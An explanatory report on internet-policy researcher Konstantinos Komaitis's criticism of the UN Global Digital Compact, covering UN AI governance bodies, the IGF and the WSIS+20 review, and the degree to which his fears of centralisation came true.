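# Konstantinos Komaitis on the UN Global Digital Compact and the UN's AI governance bodies

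## Who is Konstantinos Komaitis, and which UN bodies does he write about?

Konstantinos Komaitis is an internet policy researcher at the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington. He writes about who makes the rules for the internet and, more recently, for artificial intelligence. Since 2023 he has followed several new United Nations projects: the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology and AI; an advisory body on AI that finished its work in 2024; and a scientific panel and an annual conference on AI, both created by states in 2025. He often asks whether these projects strengthen or displace the older forums where governments, companies, engineers and civil society already work together.

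Komaitis trained in law and worked on internet policy before turning to AI. According to an old speaker biography at WAN-IFRA, the news publishers' association, he earned a law degree in Thessaloniki, two master's degrees in law at Sheffield and Strathclyde, and a doctorate. He was a senior lecturer at the University of Strathclyde in Glasgow for seven years, teaching internet policy, and wrote a book on domain name regulation. He also chaired the Non-Commercial Users Constituency at ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the internet's naming system.

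Komaitis then spent roughly ten years at the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet and helps fund the engineers who write its standards. He now defends institutions of this kind. As a senior director there, he worked on the transition of the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority. The transition ended in 2016, when the US government gave up its contract over the internet's central registries of names and addresses. It left them to ICANN and the companies, engineers, users and governments that take part in ICANN.

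After working on data governance at The New York Times, he moved to the Atlantic Council. He was still a nonresident fellow there in June 2023, according to *GNI welcomes Konstantinos Komaitis as an Academic Member* (2023), published by the Global Network Initiative, a coalition of technology companies, civil society groups, academics and investors. He is now a resident senior fellow with the Democracy + Tech Initiative at the Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), and he leads the Council's work on global digital governance from Geneva. His DFRLab staff biography, *Konstantinos Komaitis*, and his contributor page at Tech Policy Press both list this post. The DFRLab biography also places him on the Global Network Initiative's board, but the coalition's own list, *Board of Directors*, names him as an alternate member in the academic group.

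Early in 2024 Komaitis delivered two statements to the UN on the Compact, *First Statement of Konstantinos Komaitis to the United Nations* and *Second Statement of Konstantinos Komaitis to the United Nations*. In 2025 he sent written comments, *WSIS+20 Consultation Input*, to a UN review. He made those comments in a personal capacity, so they don't represent the Atlantic Council's views.

### Two ways of making rules

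Komaitis uses two terms throughout his writing on the subject. Multistakeholder governance is rule-making and coordination in which governments, companies, engineers, academics and civil society all take part. Multilateral governance is decision-making by states, usually through negotiation in a body such as the UN. States may consult others, but only states decide.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the technical standards that let networks and devices exchange data. It has no formal membership and no seats for countries, and people take part as individuals even when an employer pays for their time. Anyone can post a draft, which a working group then debates, mostly on a public mailing list. The group does not vote. Its chairs judge whether it has reached "rough consensus", which means that it has dealt with the serious technical objections even if some people remain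 unhappy. The draft then goes out to the whole IETF for last comments, and a steering group of experienced engineers approves it before it becomes a published standard. TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, took about four years and 28 drafts. Nobody has to use a published standard, so it succeeds only if companies and programmers build it into their products.

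The UN General Assembly has 193 member states with one vote each. For its 2025 resolution on the two new AI bodies, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, the Assembly's president was to appoint two diplomats, one from a developed and one from a developing country, to run negotiations among governments and consult everyone else. Delegations then revised the text. The second revision, in June 2025, mentioned the "non-military domain" only when describing the earlier Compact. By the fourth revision, on 17 July, negotiators had added a clause that kept the new bodies out of military AI. The clause stayed in the final version, which the Assembly adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. A company or a university could comment on the drafts or lobby a friendly delegation, but only states could approve or block the text.

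The contrast is slightly oversimplified, since governments also do a lot in the multistakeholder model. In *The Internet Had a North Star* (2026), Komaitis describes a division of labour in which engineers wrote the standards, companies built the services and governments set broad public policy.

### What states agreed in Geneva and Tunis

The older settlement Komaitis has in mind dates from the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), which the UN held in two parts. He told a UN consultation in his June 2025 statement on WSIS that he was in Tunis for the second part, and he has followed the process ever since.

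At a summit in Geneva in December 2003, states adopted a Declaration of Principles and a Plan of Action for spreading access to information technology, but they could not agree on who should run the internet. Several governments wanted an intergovernmental body to take charge of domain names. The United States, which then supervised ICANN, opposed this. The summit asked the UN Secretary-General to set up a working group on the problem.

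States more or less settled the question in Tunis in November 2005. They left ICANN and the engineers' organisations in place, and in the Tunis Agenda for the Information Society they adopted a working definition of internet governance as something that governments, the private sector and civil society do together, each in its own role. Supporters of the multistakeholder model treat the Agenda as its founding document because of that definition. But the same governments also reserved authority over internet-related public policy to states and called for "enhanced cooperation" among themselves on such policy, so people who want a larger role for governments can cite the Agenda too.

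The summit also created the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), an annual UN meeting first held in Athens in 2006. Any stakeholder can attend and discuss any public policy question about the internet, exchange good practice, draw attention to new problems and, where appropriate, make recommendations. The IGF cannot oversee anyone or make binding decisions, and its mandate bars it from replacing existing institutions or getting involved in the internet's day-to-day operation. It has an effect only through what participants do afterward with what they heard. CircleID's *WSIS+20 a small light of hope in a darkening political landscape* reported that, after twenty years of periodic renewal, states made the IGF permanent in December 2025 at the end of WSIS+20, the UN's twenty-year review of the summit.

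### The Advisory Body and the Compact

The Secretary-General convened the High-level Advisory Body on AI (the Advisory Body) on 26 October 2023, for twelve months. He chose its 39 members, from 33 countries, out of more than 2,000 nominations, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. Members served in a personal capacity. They came from government, business, civil society and research, so the group was multistakeholder, but it could only give advice.

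Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, appeared in September 2024. Much of the report's case for a UN role rests on a count of which countries had joined seven AI initiatives outside the UN, among them the OECD's AI principles and the Bletchley Declaration from the first AI safety summit. Seven rich countries had joined all of them, and 118 countries, mostly in the global South, had joined none. The report makes seven recommendations. It also discusses an international AI agency but does not recommend creating one.

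States adopted the Global Digital Compact (the Compact) the same month, on 22 September 2024, as an annex to a wider agreement called the Pact for the Future. They did so after negotiations that Komaitis had expected to take place "behind the closed doors" of UN headquarters. In the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*, governments set themselves five objectives:

1. close digital divides and speed up progress on the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030;
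2. widen inclusion in the digital economy and its benefits;
3. foster an open, safe and secure digital space that respects human rights;
4. advance responsible, equitable and interoperable approaches to governing data;
5. enhance international governance of AI "for the benefit of humanity".

Under the third objective, governments wrote that internet governance must remain global and multistakeholder, and they acknowledged the IGF as the primary multistakeholder platform for discussing it. Under the fifth, they agreed to assess where AI is heading, make national approaches to governing it more compatible, help developing countries build and govern AI systems, and promote transparency and human oversight. All of this covers only civilian uses. They also committed to establishing a scientific panel on AI and starting a global dialogue on governing it.

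Both ideas are also in the Advisory Body's report, and IISD, a research institute that covers UN negotiations, describes them as recommendations of the Advisory Body that came before the Compact. The order of events is less tidy. According to Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact*, the first full draft of the Compact, from 1 April 2024, already contained a scientific panel and an annual dialogue. The Advisory Body had by then published only its interim report. The two processes ran side by side, and the results overlap a good deal:

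| Advisory Body's recommendation | Nearest provision in the Compact |
|---|---|
| 1. International scientific panel on AI | Commitment to establish one |
| 2. Twice-yearly policy dialogue on AI governance | Commitment to start a dialogue, with no set frequency |
| 3. AI standards exchange | Call on standards organisations to collaborate |
| 4. Capacity development network | Encouragement of international partnerships for training and access to computing |
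| 5. Global fund for AI | Request that the Secretary-General propose voluntary financing options |
| 6. Global AI data framework | Working group on data governance in general, under an existing UN commission |
| 7. AI office in the UN Secretariat | Request for a proposal for an office that builds on the Tech Envoy's office |

The Tech Envoy's office was the Secretary-General's technology office in New York. It is now the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET).

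### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

The Compact held little beyond the names of the two AI bodies. States filled in the rest in the resolution of August 2025.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel) has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, none may work for the UN, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. The UN ran an open call from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and received more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the UN's *FAQ* on the Panel. The Secretary-General recommended 40 people, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. The members are 19 women and 21 men from all five UN regional groups. At their first meeting, on 3 March, they elected as co-chairs Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist and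 Turing Award winner, and Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate.

The Panel's main job is to write an annual report summarizing existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The report has to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the members may set out the evidence on a risk but may not tell governments which law to pass. They can also issue shorter thematic briefs, form working groups, consult outside experts informally and update the General Assembly up to twice a year, but they cannot set or enforce rules.

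Negotiators disagreed over how much influence governments should have over the Panel. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the talks in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. His side wanted a limited channel for governments to guide the Panel's administration, and more say over nominations. Richer countries opposed any such channel, and the final text has none. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, by contrast, governments review the drafts and approve the summaries, and an assessment takes six to seven years. The AI panel has no such plenary of states overseeing it, but it has to develop its own working methods while producing a report every year. Negotiators widely agreed on keeping technology companies at a distance, although Oweke points out that four of the 40 members have their main job at a large US technology firm.

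States were also wary of the UN's own offices. Oweke says they did not want to give ODET the Panel's secretariat. In the resolution, they asked for support from across the UN system. In practice, ODET and its head, Amandeep Gill, coordinate the secretariat, with staff from two UN agencies, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO. The UN says that the secretariat does not direct the science and that nobody at the UN reviews or approves the findings.

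The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of up to two days, held alongside another UN event and alternating between Geneva and New York. Governments and "all relevant stakeholders" can take part. Its agenda includes safe and trustworthy AI systems, human rights, open-source models, and the lack of computing power and skills in poorer countries. The Dialogue has no regulatory powers. For each meeting, the president of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. They pick the main topics and write a summary afterwards. According to UN ODET's *Global Cooperation on AI Governance*, the first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, with more than 3,000 participants and 163 countries represented, and the second will be in New York on 3–4 May 2027.

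The one fixed link between the two bodies is the Panel's annual report, which it must present at the Dialogue. In Geneva, according to the programme that eTrade for all published, the presentation had a one-hour plenary slot straight after the opening ceremony. The Panel had existed for only five months, and ODET calls this first assessment a preliminary report. Participants do not have to respond to the findings, but any reactions can be included in the co-chairs' summary. In 2027, the co-chairs of the New York meeting will also hold consultations among governments to agree "common understandings" on priorities for international AI governance. The co-chairs are to take the earlier summaries and other stakeholders' contributions into account, but only governments will agree the understandings. The outcome will then feed into the General Assembly's review of the Compact, also due in 2027,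 at which states may decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue in their present form.

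## Why did Komaitis see the Global Digital Compact as a threat to existing forums?

Komaitis came out against the Compact eighteen months before states adopted it. He had few objections to its goals, but he thought the UN already had a process for these questions, WSIS, and that engineers, companies and civil society groups already had working ways of running the internet. He thought a new agreement among governments would draw attention, money and eventually authority away from both. He made this case between March 2023 and October 2024 in two essays, three submissions to the UN and two assessments of the finished text. His view of the UN's motives grew harsher over that period.

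### From a decentralised network to decentralised governance

Komaitis bases his argument on how the internet works. Thousands of separate networks exchange traffic using shared standards, and no single operator controls the whole. In his April 2023 submission to the United Nations, he cites two of the design goals that the internet pioneer David Clark described: communication must survive the loss of individual networks, and different parties must be able to manage their own parts of the system. Komaitis concludes that such a network needs distributed governance too. He writes that states would fragment the internet if they made all the decisions.

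Komaitis (2023) argues in *The UN Wants More Say Over the Future of the Internet* that a model that lets people take part without a government's permission is worth keeping. His reasons are that concentrated power tends to corrupt and that more and more governments are trying to silence their critics.

I find the political reason stronger than the technical one.

Clark's goals concern the management of network equipment and addresses, and they don't settle who should decide on privacy law or AI safety. Komaitis also admits in the same essay that decentralised architecture "is not a panacea". During the two decades of multistakeholder governance that he praises, the largest services became more valuable and harder to leave as more people joined them, and a few companies gained enormous power.

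The UN's own case for the Compact begins with that concentration of power. In his May 2023 policy brief, *A Global Digital Compact*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres wrote that 2.7 billion people were still offline, that a handful of platforms and states held most of the wealth from digital technology, and that companies were selling AI products before anyone had properly assessed the consequences. He argued that governments were constantly behind. He called the UN "only one actor in this firmament", but the only global body able to bring everyone together.

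In *The Importance of the Internet Governance Forum*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations after the IGF's October 2023 meeting in Kyoto, Komaitis complained that Guterres's recorded message to participants mentioned a "governance gap" without saying much about what it was. The brief had described the gap at length five months earlier, though the complaint may be fair to the message itself. Komaitis makes a better reply in the same essay when he argues that formal attempts at digital cooperation have produced little compared with informal ones.

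He also narrowed his warning there, which made it easier to defend. In March he had called it "probable" that the UN would gradually take over internet governance. By October he was saying that the internet's architecture makes it impossible for the UN to take over the internet itself. He now warned that a text negotiated by states could become the main source of norms for internet policy, and that engineers and civil society groups would have no part in writing those norms.

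### Duplicated work and a tired IGF

Komaitis's March 2023 essay lists work that the Compact would repeat. ITU and UNICEF were already connecting schools through the Giga project. UNESCO was drafting guidelines on regulating digital platforms, and both ITU and UNESCO had AI programmes. The UN also had a group on data protection and privacy.

Every item on that list belongs to the UN. The list is good evidence that UN agencies overlap, but little evidence of whether the Compact would displace forums outside the UN. Komaitis's argument about those forums relies on a point he made in October 2023 about scarce resources. A civil society group with one person working on internet policy can't follow the IGF, WSIS and a new process in New York at once. If governments treat the new process as the important one, that person has to attend it instead of the IGF.

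In his statement to the UN on 13 February 2024, Komaitis gave examples of what he wanted to protect. He pointed to network operators who swap technical information, and to Mutually Agreed Norms for Routing Security, an initiative whose participants fix common weaknesses in how internet traffic is routed. He also named the IETF, the Global Network Initiative and the IGF. He said that governments take part directly in some of these, and that in others they are "at the receiving end". He asked states to work within such arrangements instead of replacing them.

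In March 2023 Komaitis wrote that the IGF had suffered from "fatigue, complacency and a lack of vision", and that people had used the word multistakeholder so loosely that it had lost its substance. He conceded that the model had not produced transformative results, but argued that its value lies in letting people take part without permission and in exposing what governments and companies do. In October he added that a lack of "concrete" results does not mean a lack of impact, since the IGF helps to shape norms.

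The concession weakens part of his case. Komaitis's best examples of successful multistakeholder governance are bodies like the IETF, whose standards people use every day, but the Compact was never likely to replace the IETF. The forum most exposed to competition was the IGF, where he has the least evidence of success. His argument about access still holds, because a forum that needs reform can still be the only UN meeting where an engineer or an activist speaks on the same footing as a minister. Komaitis wanted to reform the IGF, and he thought the Compact would undermine it before that happened.

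### What he asked for and what he got

On 1 March 2024, while two diplomats from Sweden and Zambia were preparing the first draft, Komaitis asked states to do four things:

1. commit to a single, open, global and interoperable internet, without reopening the norms behind it;
2. acknowledge that connectivity, data governance and new technologies require the participation of people outside government;
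3. find ways to finance the Sustainable Development Goals and close the digital divide;
4. uphold existing processes, especially the IGF, and avoid displacing or undermining them.

He got much of the fourth on paper, because states endorsed the IGF and multistakeholder internet governance in the Compact. The third went less well. Alison Gillwald, who directs the think tank Research ICT Africa, says that negotiators eroded the commitments to international funding for anything other than AI. Her comments appear with his in *Reactions to the Adoption of the UN Global Digital Compact* (Hendrix, 2024).

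Komaitis's main complaint afterwards was about the process. *a brave new reality after the UN's Global Digital Compact* (Komaitis, 2024) says the organisers "choreographed" their consultations to look inclusive. Speakers from outside government were cut off after two minutes each, and the diplomats in charge once ended a session early while people were still waiting to speak. In February and March, however, he had thanked the same diplomats for an inclusive process. His thanks may have been ordinary courtesy, and the hardest bargaining came later.

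Other evidence from that later stage supports him. In July 2024 the negotiators put the third revision under a "silence procedure", in which a text counts as agreed unless a delegation objects by a deadline. Some delegations objected. According to the *Joint Statement* (2024) from CIPESA, an African digital rights organisation, the negotiators had published every earlier revision but not this one, so groups that had spent two years on the Compact could not see the text that governments were arguing over.

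His judgement of the final text is less consistent. On 1 October he credited the Compact with a section on human rights, which he called significant progress, and another on connectivity, which he said needed urgent attention. A week later, in Hendrix's collection, he called the text "weak and vague" on both subjects. The two views are consistent if he welcomed the inclusion of these topics but disliked the commitments. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States* (2024) likewise reports that the human rights language grew vaguer between the first draft and the last.

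Rebecca MacKinnon of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, is less critical of the vagueness. She says the text had to be broad for every government to accept it, and that it includes terms civil society had asked for, such as support for open-source software and open data. The details would come when governments, companies and civil society put it into practice. But she shares one of Komaitis's fears, warning that some governments that restrict civil society at home have an interest in keeping it out of internet governance as well.

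Gillwald disagrees with Komaitis more fundamentally. He thought the UN should have waited for the WSIS review in 2025, and said the Compact "tried to do too much too fast". Gillwald thinks the Compact is flawed but "our only hope" of mobilising the cooperation needed to reduce digital inequality, and she considers it a small triumph that states agreed on anything. She is thinking of people, many of them in Africa, who are barely online and hardly represented in the data behind AI systems. Keeping the existing forums as they are appeals less to them.

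Lauren Compere of the investment firm Boston Common Asset Management raises a concern that Komaitis's essays mostly leave aside. She objects to the Compact's call for technology companies to help design the frameworks that hold them accountable, and wants governments and civil society to lead. Multistakeholder processes include companies by design, so anyone who shares her concern will want to know how much power companies have in them.

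### The forum states dropped and the office they kept

Komaitis's most detailed example of centralisation is the Digital Cooperation Forum, which Guterres proposed in the May 2023 brief as an annual meeting to follow up on the Compact. The new forum would be the hub, with existing forums as the spokes, and would help them spot gaps and avoid repeating one another's work. Komaitis saw the proposal as an attempt to put the UN at the centre.

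The brief supports both sides. Guterres wrote that the forum would not negotiate outcomes and that the IGF, ICANN and the IETF would continue their work on internet governance. Governments, outside groups and UN bodies would together advise on the agenda. But he also wrote that anyone who wanted to help implement the Compact would have to endorse its principles and commit to aligning their own policies with them. The IETF has no such requirement for posting a draft. This entry condition seems closer to what Komaitis feared than the hub and spokes, though he doesn't mention it in his October 2024 analysis.

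States dropped the forum, which Komaitis says neither governments nor the internet community supported. He says the ambition behind it remained in the Compact's paragraph on the Tech Envoy's office. He quotes states as requesting a proposal for "an Office of the Secretary General's Tech Envoy on Technology" and calls this "centralization at its best".

States adopted slightly different wording. The United Nations' *Follow-up and review action 10* reproduces the paragraph, which requests a proposal for "an office, building on and incorporating the activities and resources" of the existing one. Both versions include the phrase about working closely with existing mechanisms. Komaitis leaves out the next sentence, where states ask for details of the office's structure, location, staffing and mandate renewal. He also gives little attention to the words "system-wide coordination". In the UN this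 means coordination among its own agencies, and it gives the office no authority over ICANN or the engineers.

He also claims that the coordinating functions under the Secretary-General "will not be accountable to member states or the wider multistakeholder community". The part about member states is wrong, or at least far too strong. The head of the office does report to the Secretary-General, but states control the budget, and they used that control almost at once. Guterres asked for 16 posts on the UN's regular budget, of which six already existed with donor funding and ten were new. In *Revised estimates resulting from General Assembly resolution 79/1* (2024), the UN Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions, which examines such requests for the Assembly, advised against all ten new posts. It also wanted a full map of existing coordination groups, to avoid duplication,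 and a review of the office's size and structure in the next budget.

The Assembly approved the office on 24 December 2024, and its budget committee followed this advice, according to CADE's *UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies established*. The office had received about $5.3 million in voluntary contributions from 2021 to November 2024, including $1.8 million from the European Union and $1.5 million from a private foundation. Moving its core posts to the regular budget gave all member states a say over them, which probably made the office more accountable to states.

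The second half of his claim is correct. The office's mandate includes facilitating discussion among stakeholders, but none of these decisions gives civil society, engineers or companies any power over it. The UN officials requesting the posts assured the advisory committee that the Compact "does not pursue centralized digital cooperation" and that the office would not supervise other agencies.

Komaitis also objects to the office's location in New York. UN institutions in Geneva generally accept statements and submissions from civil society, he writes. In New York, outside groups find it harder to reach diplomats or get a speaking slot, and they need a member state as a partner to hold an event. The budget cuts made this slightly worse. Guterres had planned four of the office's 16 posts for Geneva, but the committee opposed ten posts, including three of those four, leaving one.

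Later arrangements for AI have been less centred on New York than Komaitis expected. In a July 2026 statement, the Group of 77 (G77), the bloc for which Oweke negotiated, thanked UNESCO and ITU for leading the secretariat of the first Global Dialogue, with the New York office in a supporting role. UNESCO is based in Paris and ITU in Geneva. But the New York office coordinates the Scientific Panel's secretariat, so Komaitis was partly right about where the work would go.

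### Did China and the G77 speak with one voice?

Komaitis said the Compact had two winners, the Tech Envoy's office and China. He argued that China used its ties with the G77 to promote internet governance run by states. He said China and the G77 were "mostly speaking in one voice" on the Compact, though they had not submitted common positions on space, finance and climate, the other parts of the Pact for the Future. He took this unity as a sign that the WSIS consensus was weakening.

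The G77 countries coordinated on the Compact. The G77's *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2024), which a Ugandan diplomat delivered on 12 February, insisted on each state's sovereign right to set its own rules for internet use and on a "Member State driven process". Cuba had used that phrase on the group's behalf a year earlier, and Komaitis quoted it in his first essay. Individual countries endorsed the group's position before adding their own points, as the Permanent Mission of Bangladesh to the UN (2024) did later that month.

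But on 16 April 2024 the G77 and China delivered another joint statement, this time on the Pact as a whole, with common positions on debt, development finance and climate change. Joint statements seem to have been their normal practice, so the contrast with the rest of the Pact doesn't hold.

The joint statements also contain things Komaitis wanted. In February the group supported a multistakeholder approach to internet governance, with the roles WSIS had set out, and warned against fragmenting the internet. On 29 February the G77 asked for the Compact to mention the Tunis Agenda and to build on existing mechanisms without duplicating them. Most of its other requests concerned money, skills and access to technology. A joint statement can't show who persuaded whom, and poorer countries would probably have asked for much of this without China.

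The vote on the day of adoption is another, rougher test. Russia proposed a last-minute amendment to the Pact that would have added a paragraph barring the UN from intervening in matters within a state's domestic jurisdiction. According to UN News, it would also have put deliberation among governments first, playing down the role of civil society and business. The Republic of Congo, speaking for Africa's 54 countries, responded with a motion to take no action on the amendment, according to ABC News' *UN nations endorse a 'Pact of the Future'*.

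The motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions. Russia, Belarus, North Korea, Iran, Nicaragua, Sudan and Syria voted against it. China abstained, along with Cuba, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and others. Only 50 of the UN's 193 members did not vote for the motion, so even if all 50 were in the G77, most of the bloc still voted differently from China.

This is evidence that no bloc follows China on every issue, but it doesn't refute Komaitis's narrower claim about the Compact. The vote was procedural and concerned the whole Pact, including its annexes. Russia's grievances went well beyond the internet. TASS, the Russian state news agency, reported that they included disarmament and the role of non-governmental organisations in the UN human rights office. A country could have voted to block the amendment simply because it wanted the summit to succeed.

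China's reaction is better evidence for his view than the vote is. The day after the Compact's adoption, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman welcomed it and said that China wanted global digital governance "with the UN as the main channel".

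## Did the Compact displace the older forums, as he feared?

Nine days after states adopted the Compact, Komaitis wrote that if its follow-up took place under WSIS+20, the review due in 2025, the WSIS documents from Geneva and Tunis would stay at the core of digital governance. If WSIS+20 became secondary to the Compact, he wrote, "the entire model of internet governance is up for renegotiation". At the time, nobody had settled how the review and the Compact's follow-up would relate.

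Others in the field shared his worry. The DNS Research Federation wrote that, in the worst case, the Compact's changes to WSIS language might prepare the ground for subordinating WSIS to the Compact. Holland (2024), who runs CIRA, the manager of Canada's .ca domain, warned in *What the Global Digital Compact Taught Us About Future Internet Governance Debates* that governments could gain more say at WSIS+20 unless technical operators and friendly states kept up their advocacy. European domain registries were less worried. Their association, CENTR, counted the Compact among the documents "reconfirming the multistakeholder model" in *Global Digital Compact and IG* (2024).

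Komaitis treats WSIS as a stand-in for multistakeholder governance, which weakens his test. The IGF is multistakeholder, but UN agencies carry out most WSIS work and a commission of governments reviews it. The Compact's follow-up could therefore move under WSIS and still leave engineers and civil society with little influence.

### His requests in 2025

Komaitis made two statements to the diplomats from Albania and Kenya who ran the review. In June 2025 he asked states to anchor the Compact's implementation in "the multistakeholder process and the community" of the IGF, and to secure the IGF financially and politically. In July, in *‘The multistakeholder model is the engine that powers the internet’*, he went further, asking for a permanent, funded IGF with support for its national and regional versions and saying that paragraph 34 of the Tunis Agenda "must stand".

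Paragraph 34 contains the working definition of internet governance agreed in Tunis. The definition covers both developing and applying the shared principles, norms, rules, decision-making procedures and programmes that shape the internet's evolution and use, so network operators who adopt a security norm are taking part in governance. It lists governments as one of three groups and gives them no power to license the other two, but it doesn't specify each group's role.

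In the same statement, Komaitis tried to counter some governments' reading of the Tunis phrase "enhanced cooperation" as a promise of an intergovernmental body. He argued that such cooperation already happens in many places, including ICANN's committee of governments and the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of states that support internet freedom.

### What states adopted

States adopted the result by consensus on 17 December 2025. Here is how the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025) compares with his requests:

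| What Komaitis asked for | What states adopted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep paragraph 34 | Paragraph 88 reaffirms the definition | Met |
| Make the IGF permanent | Paragraph 99 makes it "a permanent forum of the United Nations" | Met |
| Fund the IGF | Paragraphs 99 and 103 promise appropriate resources and invite a funding proposal | Partly met |
| Support national and regional IGFs | Paragraphs 97, 102 and 103 praise them and ask the IGF and its secretariat to help them, with no sum attached | Partly met |
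| Treat enhanced cooperation as something that happens in many forums | Paragraphs 91 and 92 keep the phrase and don't say where it happens | Unmet |
| Carry out the Compact through the multistakeholder process and the IGF community | Paragraphs 122 and 125 give UN agencies the planning and the IGF a chance to contribute to the 2027 review | Partly met |

Becoming permanent was a real gain for the IGF, because its existence is no longer up for negotiation at each renewal, as it was in 2010 and 2015 (dates from CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document*).

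The funding is much less certain. States promised resources "in accordance with United Nations budgetary procedures", which leaves the sums to later budget talks. They invited the Secretary-General to propose sustainable funding during the Assembly session that ended in September 2026. The IGF has a trust fund that relies on contributions and pledges, and its accounts show about $3.2 million available at the end of 2025 (Internet Governance Forum, 2026). The IGF's Multistakeholder Advisory Group, which plans its programme, was still discussing funding in February and March 2026, according to *Developments in the internet governance environment January to March 2026* (2026) from DENIC, which manages Germany's .de domain.

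It was a bad time to need UN money. Two weeks after the review ended, states agreed a 2026 budget that largely followed a proposed 15% cut in resources and a cut of almost 19% in posts, according to IISD's *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts*. The United States then withdrew from 66 international organisations, including the UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs, which hosts the IGF's secretariat (Payne and McDonald, 2026, *Twenty Years On*). Payne and McDonald, who work for Global Partners Digital, a civil society organisation that took part in the review, expect the withdrawal to affect funding.

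Some critics think that making the IGF permanent is risky, an objection summed up by the title of the Internet Governance Project's *WSIS+20 The UN Swallows the IGF* (2025). If they are right, Komaitis helped to ask for the centralisation he feared. But the UN already convened the IGF and housed its secretariat, so the change is smaller than the title suggests. CircleID's *Internet Governance in 2026* complains instead that permanence "has not translated into authority". States never gave the IGF authority, though, and Komaitis values it for shaping norms.

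Paragraph 101 is the clause most likely to change the IGF. In it, states asked the forum to set up "a dialogue among Governments with the participation of all stakeholders". Depending on who organises it, this dialogue could bring more ministers into an open meeting or create a separate track for states. Several governments have sought an intergovernmental model since 2005, according to DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment April to June 2026* (2026). An expert meeting in New York in April 2026 advised against a separate government track and recommended adapting the ministerial sessions that host countries already organise. The next IGF, in Nairobi on 14–18 December 2026, will be the first since the forum became permanent.

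### Who looks after the Compact now?

On Komaitis's main test, the outcome lies between his two scenarios, somewhat closer to the one he preferred. States reaffirmed the Geneva and Tunis documents, called the Tunis arrangements "a sound foundation", and then tied the Compact to the existing WSIS machinery in several steps.

The main body involved is the UN Group on the Information Society, a network of 31 UN organisations and 21 observers. ITU provides its secretariat from Geneva. The group had already drawn up a table matching the Compact's commitments to existing WSIS work, and states asked it to turn this into a joint road map. DENIC reports that the group presented one on 20 April 2026 to the Commission on Science and Technology for Development, the UN body that reviews WSIS progress. The agencies in charge of the WSIS "action lines", its development goals, must write plans that link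 their work to the Compact and report on them in 2027.

But the Compact will still be reviewed separately from WSIS. The Secretary-General will write a progress report on it, and the General Assembly will hold a high-level review in 2027. The next overall WSIS review is not until 2035, so for the next few years the Compact will probably get more attention from senior politicians, even if officials do much of the work through WSIS.

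States also left two coordinators in place. In paragraph 109 they noted that ODET, the former Tech Envoy's office, facilitates "system-wide coordination on digital cooperation" and supports the Compact's follow-up. In paragraph 121 they called the Geneva group the UN's inter-agency mechanism for policy coherence and programme coordination "on digital matters". The two roles are hard to tell apart. Komaitis had expected New York to take over coordination, but on paper it shares that job with Geneva.

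Sharing among UN offices does little for people outside the UN. During the negotiations, a proposal to attach a multistakeholder advisory group to the Geneva group failed to win a majority. On 14 May 2026, at ITU's prompting, the Geneva group created a consultation body with 15 to 20 members from governments, companies, civil society, the technical community, academia and international organisations. It will meet three times online and once in person each year. This is more access than Komaitis's critics of the UN might have expected, but the members will only advise, and the IGF community has no special place among them.

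The older forums gained least on AI. In paragraphs 84 to 87, states noted the Compact's approach to AI and the work to set up the Scientific Panel, and welcomed the Global Dialogue, but gave the IGF no part in either body. They also asked a group of UN agencies to map existing AI training programmes, fill the gaps and report to the Dialogue's first meeting in July 2026.

Some participants had wanted to keep the two subjects apart. According to Digital Watch's summary of the July 2025 consultation, Canada and Australia advised against duplicating the Compact's work on AI, and a trade association of technology companies wanted WSIS to defer to the new AI bodies. The IGF has kept its own AI work, and in 2026 it devoted one of four new policy networks to AI. In May, participants at EuroDIG, the European regional forum, proposed that the IGF's advisory group and the Scientific Panel exchange non-voting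 liaisons, but the advisory group postponed that discussion.

Komaitis does not appear to have published an assessment of the WSIS+20 outcome. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what’s next for AI governance?* (2026), an essay he wrote less than three months after the review, discusses the Panel and the Dialogue at length but mentions neither WSIS nor the IGF. He would have had at least one reason to object to the WSIS+20 text, which begins "We, the Ministers and heads of delegations". In October 2024 he contrasted the opening of the 2003 WSIS declaration, "We, the representatives of the peoples of the world", with a Compact written in the name of governments.

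### Exaggerated fears or successful pressure?

Komaitis seems to have overestimated the danger to the IGF's survival. In July 2025, Brazil and the EU asked for a permanent IGF, and the UK for a mandate with no time limit. The two diplomats included permanent status in their first full draft on 29 August, according to DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment in September 2025* (2025). Governments began negotiating that draft on 15 October. CircleID reports that nobody challenged the IGF's permanence in the final negotiations, where the disputes were about finance and the role of governments.

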